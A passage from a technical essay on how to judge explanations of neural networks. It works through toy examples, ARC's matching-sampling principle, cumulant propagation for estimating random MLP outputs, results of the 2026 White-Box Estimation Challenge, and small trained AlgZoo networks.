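They did this for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores rose when GPT-4 revised its descriptions in light of possible counterexamples, and when a more capable model wrote them. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so we can't infer from these results how well the method could work now.

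A high score has two limitations. First, we may be able to predict a neuron's activity without knowing what the neuron does for the network. In the adding network from the previous section, "x + y" perfectly describes unit 1, but the output doesn't depend on unit 1. Second, an explanation can help people predict outputs without being faithful. Anyone who worked out the code in Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighting example could tell from the punctuation marks that the model was wrong. ARC had the same problem when its advice could contain the answer.

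### Comparison with the sampling test

Simulatability is similar to the sampling test because both score predictions, but it concerns single outputs and usually has no compute limit. Verbal descriptions of neurons would fail under such a limit, because running GPT-2 once gives the exact activity of all 307,200 neurons on a passage, while GPT-4, a much larger model, has to do separate work to roughly predict each one. A description may still be useful to a person who wants to know what a neuron responds to.

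A simulator can predict single outputs well and still estimate their average poorly. If its predictions are always slightly too high, averaging over more inputs won't remove the error. A simulator with larger errors that cancel out could give a more accurate average.

We can roughly compare the indirect-object circuit with sampling as ways to estimate the full model's average logit difference. The circuit's average is about 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's. The full model gives the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of sentences, so if its logit differences are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 1.45. Running the full model on only 10 random sentences would then estimate its average equally well. Computing the circuit's average also requires running the ablated network on many sentences, so the circuit has no advantage over sampling for this estimate.

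It might have one if we understood its parts well enough to work out the average from the weights, but a circuit can be faithful without that understanding. Miller and colleagues note that causal scrubbing requires an explanation of each part, and that standard circuit searches no longer do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats finding a circuit and explaining its components as separate phases of research.

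Wang and colleagues explained what most of their heads do, but they never ablated the MLP layers when they scored the circuit. These layers hold about two thirds of the weights in each block of GPT-2, and the model can't do the task without those after the first. The 87% therefore includes the contribution of a large part of the network that nobody had explained.

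## Where the four tests give different verdicts

We can score an explanation exactly on all four tests for a tiny network that takes 20 bits and returns 1 if the first ten are all 1 and 0 otherwise. GPT-2 is too large for this. On random bits, the tiny network's average output is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.00098.

The network has two hidden units. One adds up bits 1 to 5 and subtracts 4, and the other does the same with bits 6 to 10. Negative results become zero, so each unit is 1 if all five of its bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum of the two units minus 1, and negative results again become zero, so it is 1 if both units are 1, and 0 otherwise. The last ten bits have no effect.

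### The rule

A good account of this network states the rule and explains how the two units together compute it. Halving 1 ten times gives the exact average with less computation than a single run of the network.

The account is also short. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten inputs out of twenty, so identifying the ten that matter takes log₂ 184,756, or about 17.5 bits. This is enough if we already know that the rule has the form "these ten are all 1". If the rule could have required each input to be 1, required it to be 0 or ignored it, specifying the rule would take 20 × log₂ 3, or about 31.7 bits. Both figures are tiny compared with the surprise without an explanation, which is 1,048,576 bits, one for each possible setting of the twenty inputs.

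To predict swaps, we also need to know which five input bits each unit checks. There are 252 ways to divide the ten input bits between the units, so this adds about 8 bits of information. Suppose the first five bits of the base input are 1 and the next five are 0, so the output is 0. If we overwrite the second unit with its value from a source input whose bits 6 to 10 are all 1, the account correctly implies that the output becomes 1. We need the extra 8 bits of information only to predict the effects of changes inside the network, since they make no difference to the average or the list of outputs.

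### Always 0

A much worse account is that the network always returns 0. This is right for 1,023 of every 1,024 inputs, or about 99.9%. It implies an average output of 0, so its squared error is (1/1024)², or about 9.54 × 10⁻⁷. This narrowly beats sampling with 1,000 runs, which has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/1,000, or about 9.76 × 10⁻⁷, where p is the true average.

The same comparison works for any probability p. Guessing zero has a squared error of p² and sampling with N runs has an MSE of p(1 − p)/N, so guessing zero is better when

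p² < p(1 − p)/N, which simplifies to p < 1/(N + 1).

This is roughly the 1/N threshold that Wu and colleagues report. For the ten-bit rule, the two methods have equal MSE at exactly 1,023 runs. However, MSE doesn't show that sampling can come very close to the true value, while guessing zero never does. With 1,000 runs, sampling has about a 37% chance of finding exactly one 1, which gives an almost perfect estimate of 0.001.

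This account does worse on the other standards, if we apply them carefully. Listing its 1,024 exceptions takes about 11,700 bits, which is 99% less than having no explanation but nearly 700 times as much as the rule. As a circuit, "always 0" is the network with everything ablated, which scores zero by definition on the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues.

Random swaps are a weak test here. If we overwrite the second unit with its value from a random source, the altered output is 1 only once in 1,024 times, so "always 0" is again right 99.9% of the time. Even 1,000 independent swaps have a 38% chance of revealing no mistake. A single swap chosen to turn the output on, like the one above, refutes the account.

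### How to stop a guess of zero from winning

One remedy is to measure errors relative to the true probability, as Wu and colleagues do in their tests on rare events. Guessing zero then always has an error of 100%. It still ranks slightly ahead of sampling with 1,000 runs, which has a typical error of 101%, but it's now clear that neither estimate is any good. A useful test should require an error well below 100%.

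A stricter measure depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, which rules out "always 0" but also plain sampling, because sampling can return zero however many runs we make. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities.

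Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. They propose a loss that includes a small constant, ε, to keep it finite when the estimate is zero. The penalty for estimating zero depends heavily on ε. With their settings closest to the Itakura–Saito loss, and ε at a thousandth of the true probability, I calculate a penalty of about 993 for an estimate of zero and 0.19 for an estimate of twice the true probability.

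 Parulekar and Liu also found that the better of two estimation methods could depend on how heavily the loss punished underestimates.

The matching sampling principle instead relies on many budgets and many questions. An estimator has to match sampling at every level of precision, but "always 0" doesn't improve with a larger budget. With 10,000 runs, sampling's MSE is already about a tenth of the MSE of "always 0".

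A lucky guess can still pass a test that uses relative error and larger budgets. A guess of 0.001, made without looking at the network, would be within 2.4% of the true average and would beat sampling with up to about 1.8 million runs. Asking many questions prevents this. If each question fixes the first five bits at random and asks for the average over the other fifteen, the answer is 1/32 when the five bits are all 1, which happens one time in 32, and 0 otherwise. Sampling then overtakes a constant guess of 0.001 at about 32 runs per question, and a constant guess of 0 at 31.

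The questions have to test knowledge of the network's structure. If they fixed the last ten bits, which have no effect, every answer would be 1/1024 and the lucky guess would do as well as before. Another safeguard, used by the Alignment Research Center in *AlgZoo*, is to average the error over networks trained from different random seeds, since an estimate for one network could be close by chance.

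### The full table

A table of all 1,048,576 outputs gives the correct output for every input, but at one bit per output it is as long as the description we would need with no explanation. It also contains no information about the hidden units, so we can't use it to predict what happens when we overwrite one.

Counting the 1s in the table gives the exact average but requires reading every entry. If we have time to read only 1,000, assuming that the rest are similar is just sampling. Under the rule Mike Winer gives in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, we should instead count the 1s we find and keep our earlier guess for the remaining entries. If that guess is 0, reading 1,000 entries reduces the squared error by only about 0.2%. If it is 1/2, the estimate is about 500 times too high.

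ARC's limit on the length of advice excludes the table. The network has 45 weights and constants, which take 1,440 bits at 32 bits each, so the table is about 700 times as long. The limit allows advice to be a constant multiple of the network's length, but no constant is large enough for every network of this kind, because each extra input bit doubles the table's length and adds only two weights to the network.

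### Two copies of the rule

A larger network could contain two copies of the first one and return 1 if either copy does, so its outputs would be the same as before. Someone might explain this network by saying that the first copy computes the rule and the second has no effect.

This one-copy account gives the exact average and matches every output. But it wrongly implies that the network would always return 0 if we switched off the first copy. The output would stay the same because the second copy would still work. A researcher who ablated one copy at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion detects the error in the one-copy account, as it does for the redundant nodes A and B in the previous section.

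If we count only the bits needed to reproduce the outputs, the one-copy account takes 17.5 bits, the same as the rule. Surprise accounting, as the Alignment Research Center describes it, also requires us to explain why the second copy never turns the output on by itself, and the coincidence that it checks the same ten bits adds another 17.5.

Knowing more about this network can make the estimate worse. Someone who knew what both copies do but assumed they were independent would estimate the average as 1 − (1 − 1/1024)², or about 0.00195. This is nearly double the true value, and about as far off as guessing zero. Someone who ignored the second copy would get the right answer from a less complete account of the network.

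The sampling test could detect the mistake in the one-copy account if its questions included ablations. Suppose each question is about the network with both copies on, the first copy off or the second copy off, chosen at random. The true average is 1/1024 in all three cases, but the one-copy account gives 0 when the first copy is off. Sampling would then do better than the account if it used more than 3,069 runs per question.

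| Account | Sampling test | Compression | Interventions | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Passes: exact average | 17.5 bits, plus 8 for the two units | Predicts every swap | Matches every output and both units |
| Always 0 | Beats up to 1,022 runs, then fails | About 11,700 bits | Fails when a swap turns the output on | Matches 99.9% of outputs, but describes no mechanism |
| Full table | Exact if read in full, but too long to be advice | 1,048,576 bits | No prediction for hidden units | Matches every output, but describes no mechanism |
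| One copy of two | Passes, unless questions include ablations | 17.5 bits for the outputs, 35 with the second copy | Fails when the first copy is off | Matches every output, but is incomplete |

### What researchers disagree about

Beating sampling is easy for the ten-bit rule because we designed the network. For networks in general, ARC conjectures only that we can always match sampling with the right advice, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even this is bold. It would mean, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategy, without having them play. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher explains why they became sceptical of the agenda after working on the theory for a little over a year.

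The difficulty also depends on which kind of sampling we have to beat. Importance sampling favors inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for that bias. If we draw each of the first ten bits as 1 with probability 0.9, two runs are enough to beat a guess of zero, while plain sampling needs more than 1,023. Choosing those bits requires some knowledge of the network. Hilton says that the strongest forms of ARC's conjecture would require beating every sampling method, including importance sampling.

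Researchers also disagree about whether beating sampling is enough. Hilton suggests that a formal explanation may only need to provide advice that allows estimates that beat sampling, but accepts that there are other ways to judge one. ARC reserves the term "full understanding" for the stricter standard of surprise accounting. Anyone who judges explanations by interventions or faithfulness would reject the one-copy account, however well it predicted the network's outputs.

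The four tests also differ on whether an explanation has to beat sampling at all. In *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center calls its partial account of a small trained network incomplete because the account has not yielded an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. By the other standards, an account can be good without yielding any average. Suppose the 20 bits came from people's choices instead of coin flips. Someone who knew the rule and both hidden units could still predict the result of every swap, but couldn't work out the average without knowing how often people set the first ten bits all to 1. For example, if the first ten bits were always all 0 or all 1, with equal probability, the average would be 1/2 instead of 1/1024.

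## Can analysis of the weights beat sampling on random networks?

The ten-bit network is easy to analyse because it computes a simple rule, which a network with random weights lacks. Every network has random weights before training. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Wu and colleagues compare random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, with training as the much harder next step. For wide random networks with few layers, they can estimate the average output from the weights, without running the network. Their estimates are much more accurate than those from black-box sampling with the same compute.

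The networks are MLPs in which every layer has width n, and both the weights and the inputs are drawn from Gaussian distributions. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and has to estimate the average of each output over random inputs. This average is usually not zero, and it depends on the network's particular weights. Averaged over all possible weights, every output is zero, because reversing the signs of the last weight matrix reverses the signs of the outputs. Knowing only the distribution of the weights therefore doesn't help. Most earlier theory of wide random networks fixes the input and averages over the weights, so it doesn't give the average over inputs for one particular network.

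### Cumulant propagation

The method uses cumulants to track how the values in each layer are distributed over random inputs. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants involve up to three neurons, and for a single neuron they measure how lopsided its distribution is. All cumulants above second order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

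We first choose a maximum order K, and then go through the network once:

1. **Start with the inputs.** Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and all the other cumulants are zero.
2. **Multiply by a grid of weights, W.** If the means are μ and the covariances are Σ, the new means are Wμ and the new covariances are WΣWᵀ. Third-order cumulants need three copies of W, and so on. This step adds no error of its own.
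3. **Apply the activation function.** This step is approximate, because the exact answer depends on cumulants of every order.
4. **Repeat for each layer.** The means at the last layer are the estimate.

The third step uses Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t. If t has a standard Gaussian distribution, these polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, which makes them convenient building blocks. The activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, called ReLU, is

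ReLU(t) = 0.399 + 0.5t + 0.199(t² − 1) + …

The first coefficient is the mean of the output. The others determine how a correlation between two neurons survives the activation function. If two neurons have variance 1 and covariance c, and are jointly Gaussian, their covariance after ReLU is

0.25c + 0.080c² + 0.007c⁴ + …

When c is small, the first term gives nearly the whole answer. In a wide random network, c is typically about 1/√n, where n is the width. At a width of 256, c is about 1/16, and the second term is 2% of the first.

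### One layer by hand

Take two independent standard Gaussian inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and z₂ = x₁

Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0. The variance of z₁ is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, the variance of z₂ is also 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Both are exactly Gaussian, because a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is Gaussian.

For a Gaussian number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the output of ReLU has

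mean a = μΦ(μ/σ) + σg(μ/σ)

mean square b = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσg(μ/σ)

where g is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The variance is b − a². For our two units, μ = 0 and σ = 1, so the mean is g(0) = 1/√(2π), or 0.399. The mean square is 1/2, because ReLU keeps the positive half of the distribution and turns the rest into zero. The variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341.

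With K = 2, the method uses only the first term for the covariance between different neurons, which gives 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Suppose a unit in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first and applies ReLU again. The difference has mean 0, an estimated variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382, and therefore a standard deviation of 0.618. If we treat the difference as Gaussian, its mean after ReLU is 0.618 × 0.399 = 0.246.

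| Quantity | Estimate | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each first-layer output | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Variance of each first-layer output | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Covariance of the two outputs | 0.150 | 0.180 |
| Mean of the second-layer unit | 0.246 | 0.178 |

The method computes the first layer's means exactly, so it makes no error on networks with one hidden layer. Its estimate of the second layer's mean is 38% too high. Using the exact covariance would reduce the error only to 27%, mainly because the difference is far from Gaussian. It is exactly zero 35% of the time, whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative.

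The approximation is much better in a wide network, where each unit sums hundreds of weakly related numbers and the result is close to Gaussian. Wu and colleagues found that the method does badly on narrow networks, especially deep ones, and that tracking more cumulants can make it worse on narrow networks.

### Neurons paired with themselves

The Hermite series works well for the covariance between two different neurons because c is small. For a neuron paired with itself, c is the variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. In our example, the first term of the series would give a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, 27% too low. The error would be just as large in a wider network, and it would distort the means in the next layer.

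We can avoid this problem for variances by calculating them directly, as we did above, since each one involves only one neuron. The same problem occurs at higher orders whenever a neuron's index appears more than once, for example in a third-order cumulant that involves neuron 5 twice and neuron 8 once. Wu and colleagues handle these cases by also taking Hermite series of the powers of the activation function, such as ReLU squared.

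When K is odd, the method makes one further correction by tracking a single summary number from the next order up. With K = 1, for example, it tracks all the means and the average variance. This takes much less computation than tracking every covariance, but it stops the method from using the wrong spread when it applies the activation function.

When the researchers removed both corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling. The Alignment Research Center says it found these details only because it had refocused its research on beating sampling. The basic idea dates from its 2022 paper on the presumption of independence.

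### Storing the higher cumulants

A layer of width n has n³ third-order cumulants, or about 16.8 million when n is 256, and passing them through a grid of weights directly takes about n⁴ multiplications. The factorized version of the algorithm stores them as products of smaller tables, with about n² numbers in total, and keeps them in this form from one layer to the next. It gives the same estimate about n times faster for any K of 3 or more.

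But the factorized version takes more computation than the ordinary one when a network is deep enough relative to its width. 504aldo, an entrant in ARC's later contest, explains in *Everything we tried* that each ReLU layer creates new departures from a Gaussian distribution, and the algorithm has to carry each layer's contribution through all the later layers. The work therefore grows with the square of the number of layers.

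### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose we want a mean squared error of about ε². Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, and each run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so the total time is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove two results about their algorithms:

- The basic version reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling.
- The factorized version does so in time of order n/ε², a factor of n faster, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n².

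For K = 2, passing the covariances through a grid of weights takes about as much computation as running the network n times, where n is the width. With that much computation, the mean squared error is proportional to 1/n for sampling and 1/n² for covariance propagation. At a width of 256, these are 1/256 and 1/65,536, ignoring constant factors. The error of order-K propagation shrinks like 1/nᴷ, so raising K makes the estimate more precise, as adding runs does for sampling. The second theorem needs ε to be small because factorizing saves nothing until K reaches 3.

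Both theorems require polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to general activation functions. The theorems also assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows, and that ε shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The error is averaged over random weights, so the estimate can still be poor on occasional networks. The constant factors could be large, so the theorems guarantee nothing about any particular width.

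Those constants depend on depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the depth would multiply this bound by 8 when K = 3 and by 16 when K = 4. The error of sampling, relative to the variance of the outputs, doesn't grow with depth.

### Experiments at realistic widths

The researchers tested ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer, between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. They ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to get a reliable estimate of the true value. They then compared the methods' errors at equal numbers of arithmetic operations, averaging over five sets of random weights.

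| Hidden layers (width 256) | Factorized cumulant propagation compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

A method that is 100 times more accurate than sampling at the same compute needs a hundredth of the compute to match sampling's accuracy. With 4 hidden layers, cumulant propagation was more accurate than sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. The results were similar for two other common activation functions, GELU and tanh.

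Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than chance would, was between 1 and 10 times better than ordinary sampling. This gain was smaller than that from cumulant propagation in the shallower networks, but it raises the separate question of whether beating sampling requires any understanding.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center says its algorithms often take longer to run than sampling on real hardware, because it made no serious attempt to optimise them. Wu and colleagues think more engineering would fix this. Counting operations is reasonable because the sampling test is about compute, but for now sampling might still be the faster way to get an answer.

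### Rare events and training

To create rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a threshold that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of crossing the threshold. They gave cumulant propagation with K = 3 about as much compute as 5,695 runs of the network.

For events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, or about one in 570,000, cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30% of the true probability. Sampling with 5,695 runs would have a typical error of about 1,000%, and guessing zero would have an error of 100%. Cumulant propagation remained better than every alternative the researchers tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

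The method can do this because it doesn't need to observe the event. It estimates the shape of the whole distribution and calculates how much of it lies above the threshold. This works if a few cumulants describe the distribution's tail well, which is plausible when each number is the sum of many small random contributions.

Cumulant propagation can also replace sampling in training, because we can calculate how its estimate would change with each weight. Wu and colleagues used it to train a network 8 numbers wide to imitate a random network 16 numbers wide, both with four hidden layers. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with similar compute per step. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as training made the weights less random. The networks were also very narrow, and the method works worst on narrow networks.

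### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* opened the problem to outsiders, starting with a warm-up round in late May. ARC said it was very confident that its methods could be significantly improved, particularly on deeper networks. The challenge allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to use no sampling at all.

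Entrants submitted a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activity of every neuron. AIcrowd, the competition platform that ran the contest with ARC, ranked entries by their error on the last layer, multiplied by the share of the compute budget they used. In the main rounds, the formula was

score = MSE × max(0.1, compute used / budget)

so lower scores were better, and using less than a tenth of the budget earned no further reduction. Ordinary sampling gets about the same score whether it uses a tenth of the budget or all of it, because halving the number of runs doubles the error. This makes it a convenient yardstick. In every round, the budget was enough for about 65,000 runs of the network.

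| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers ÷ width | Budget (operations per network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

If the conjecture about depth is right, cumulant propagation should do worst where the ratio of layers to width is highest. In the warm-up, the leading entries appeared to combine variants of third-order cumulant propagation with learned networks that took the cumulant estimates as inputs and adjusted the answer. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* then announced a network four times as deep, with four times the budget.

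### Sampling wins at 32 layers

According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The details come from participants' own write-ups. One participant, jamesrahenry (2026), collected many of these in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*.

| Phase 1 method | Score on the public leaderboard |
|---|---|
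| Ordinary sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Team Puffi's improved sampling | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Team Puffi's analytic method | 16.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Team Puffi's improved sampling was about seven times better than ordinary sampling, the simplest kind, but its analytic method was about two and a half times worse. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* describes another analytic entry, which scored 10 × 10⁻⁷, also worse than ordinary sampling. Both analytic methods therefore fail the sampling test at this depth.

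One simple improvement to sampling is to adjust the random inputs so that their covariances match those of the Gaussian distribution exactly. In the participant write-up *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, this halved the error to about 4 × 10⁻⁶ with almost no extra compute. Covariance propagation had an error of 84 × 10⁻⁶. It takes much less compute, but that counts for little under the scoring rule.

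Other improvements require looking inside the network. Several entries saved compute by skipping neurons that almost never became active. Team Puffi also used an analytic estimate of the first nine layers to correct its sampled answer, which reduced the error by 17.6%. Some of the advantage of the winning sampling methods in Phase 1 therefore came from analysing the weights, and these methods were often not black-box.

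The write-ups also help explain why the analytic methods failed. jamesrahenry reports an experiment in which a participant, trim_qewas, gave an estimator the true means and covariances at every layer. It would then have scored 0.55 × 10⁻⁷, better than Team Puffi's improved sampling. Treating a layer as Gaussian is therefore a fairly good approximation if the means and covariances are right, but small errors in them build up over 32 layers.

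Team Puffi found that the error grew roughly as the depth to the power 2.7 for K = 3 and 4.1 for K = 4, close to the powers of 3 and 4 that Wu and colleagues conjectured. The team's own analytic method reduced the power to 2.2 by keeping a compressed version of the fourth-order cumulants. It was more accurate than the full fourth-order method and used about a two-hundredth of the compute.

Phase 1 doesn't refute ARC's prediction about the best possible algorithms, since the contest shows only what people found in a few weeks. But ARC had hoped the greater depth would encourage better analysis of the networks, and entrants mostly found it easier to improve sampling.

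### Analysis wins on wider networks

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. It still expected 16 layers to be a challenge.

According to its participant write-up, *Complementary errors beat either branch*, one early entry gave 75% of the weight to covariance propagation and 25% to an improved sampling estimate, and its error was about 25% lower than that of covariance propagation alone. The errors of the two estimates were almost uncorrelated, so they partly cancelled. These weights are optimal if the errors are independent and the sampling estimate has three times the mean squared error of covariance propagation, in which case combining them reduces the mean squared error of covariance propagation by exactly a quarter.

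Purely analytic methods soon did much better. 504aldo, who entered alone and was about tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard on 10 September, used third-order cumulant propagation. ARC's factorized algorithm would have taken 3.7 times the budget on these networks, so much of the work went into making it cheaper. The main improvements in accuracy were:

| Method | MSE on the last layer |
|---|---|
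| Covariance propagation | 393 × 10⁻⁸ |
| With third-order cumulants | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| With approximate fourth-order cumulants | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

After further savings in compute, the entry scored 0.54 × 10⁻⁸. 504aldo estimates that ordinary sampling would score about 120 × 10⁻⁸, roughly 200 times worse. Part of the gap comes from faster matrix multiplication, which reduced the entry's compute by about 30% and could also speed up sampling. Without this speedup, the entry would still be about 150 times better.

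These networks have the same ratio of depth to width as those in Wu and colleagues' four-layer experiments, where analysis also easily beat sampling. Together with the result at 32 layers, this is good evidence that the ratio largely determines which approach is better.

The approximation for the fourth-order cumulants is less satisfying as an explanation. 504aldo found that an important part of them was nearly proportional to the covariances, and replaced that part with the covariances multiplied by one number per layer. 504aldo chose the numbers by fitting them to eight public networks, and doesn't know why the near-proportionality holds. The AI model Claude wrote all of the entry's code under 504aldo's direction.

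The top entries on the leaderboard did better still. The leader had an error of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ and used 16% of the budget, while 504aldo, who didn't know how the leading methods worked, used 25%. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. Under AIcrowd's rules, the prizes depend on a final ranking rather than the public leaderboard. That ranking is based on a new run of each team's chosen entry, using networks that nobody has seen.

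### Other random problems

ARC has had similar success outside neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) develops methods that compete with sampling on several random problems. One is to estimate the probability that a random point satisfies every inequality in a list of random linear inequalities. Each inequality defines a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, and the point must lie in all of them. This probability is the average of a product with one factor per inequality, equal to 1 if the point satisfies that inequality and 0 otherwise. The same methods apply to counting the solutions of random logical formulas. These problems have no learned weights, so they don't test whether anyone can find the advice that the matching sampling principle requires.

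ARC also asked whether a mechanistic estimate can always do strictly better than sampling. The mean squared error of sampling is σ²/N, and its sum over N = 1, 2, 3 and so on is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total, which would make it slightly faster than sampling. The conjecture was attractive because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. If strict improvement were always possible, researchers could have searched for estimators that beat sampling, which is a precise goal that suits AI systems well.

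Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they checked in Lean. They had already found estimators with a finite total for several problems, including the random logical formulas, so the improvement is possible for some problems but not all. The counterexample doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, which requires only doing as well as sampling. They consider it only slight evidence against the principle, but it makes them less hopeful of finding a simple formal substitute for the word "mechanistic".

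## Can analysis of the weights beat sampling on trained networks?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had its clearest successes on trained networks so far with two small models, which have 10 and 32 parameters. ARC's methods for random networks work because each neuron adds up many nearly unrelated contributions, which makes the neuron's values roughly Gaussian. Training adjusts the weights together to lower the loss, so the contributions may no longer be unrelated. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that specific higher-order cumulants can matter much more in a trained network, and that ARC's algorithm would need to track them.

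For example, suppose ten neurons each take the value +1 or −1 with equal probability, and training has made the tenth equal to the product of the other nine. Any nine of them are independent, so the ten have the same cumulants up to the ninth order as ten independent neurons. A neuron in the next layer that fires only when all ten are +1 will fire on one input in 512. A method that uses cumulants only up to the fourth order can't distinguish this case from ten independent neurons, where the rate would be one in 1,024.

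Such a relationship would be extremely unlikely in a random network, but a trained network might learn it because it helps with the task. We could correct the estimate by tracking a single tenth-order cumulant, if we knew which one. A layer of 256 neurons has about 280 million billion sets of ten, too many to track them all. ARC hopes that advice can identify which cumulants the estimator should track.

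### A network with ten parameters

*AlgZoo* is the Alignment Research Center's collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on the ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons:

h_new = ReLU(A h_old + b x)

Here x is the latest number, h holds the values of the hidden neurons, and A and b are weights. After the last number, another grid of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. The input numbers come from a Gaussian distribution.

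| Hidden neurons | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Much better than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second largest is the smaller. ARC's analysis of the smallest network led to a hand-built version that is always right and easier to follow. After the first number, the first neuron holds x₀ if that is positive, and the second holds −x₀ if that is positive. After the second number, the first neuron holds x₁ − x₀ if that is positive, and the second holds x₀ − x₁ if that is positive. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which is always x₁ − x₀. The score for the second position is the negative of that, so the first position wins exactly when x₀ is smaller.

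The trained network does nearly the same thing with slightly different weights. While the same neurons stay active, its output is a linear function of the inputs. The score for the second position minus the score for the first is

D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which neurons are active. If we plot x₀ against x₁, there are six regions with their own values of a₀ and a₁, all wedges that meet at the origin. The network is right whenever D has the same sign as x₀ − x₁.

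In four of the wedges, a₀ and a₁ differ, but each wedge lies entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁ and D has the right sign throughout. The other two wedges contain the line. There, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network switches its answer along a line with a slope very slightly different from 1. The angle between this line and the correct one is about 1/4,096 of a radian in each wedge, or 1/2,048 in total. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is

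1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need about 1.3 million runs to estimate the error rate to within 10%.

ARC also scored this explanation with surprise accounting:

- **14 bits** for the signs of the ten parameters, and for whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
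- **4 bits** for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four wedges away from the line.
- **22 bits** for the two near-equalities between a₀ and a₁, at 11 bits each, because 2,048 is 2¹¹.

ARC first rescales the neurons so that the weights in b are +1 and −1, which adds no surprise because it works for any weights. The total is about 40 bits, but the 4 bits seem to be double counted. After the rescaling, the ratio of a₀ to a₁ in each of those wedges is the size of one of the weights in A, which ARC has already compared with 1. Leaving them out would reduce the total to 36 bits, which makes little difference to the argument.

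ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, since training probably had to tune the two near-equalities. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable saying that it fully understands this network. This is a judgement, because ARC did not measure the amount of selection separately.

### From 32 parameters to 432

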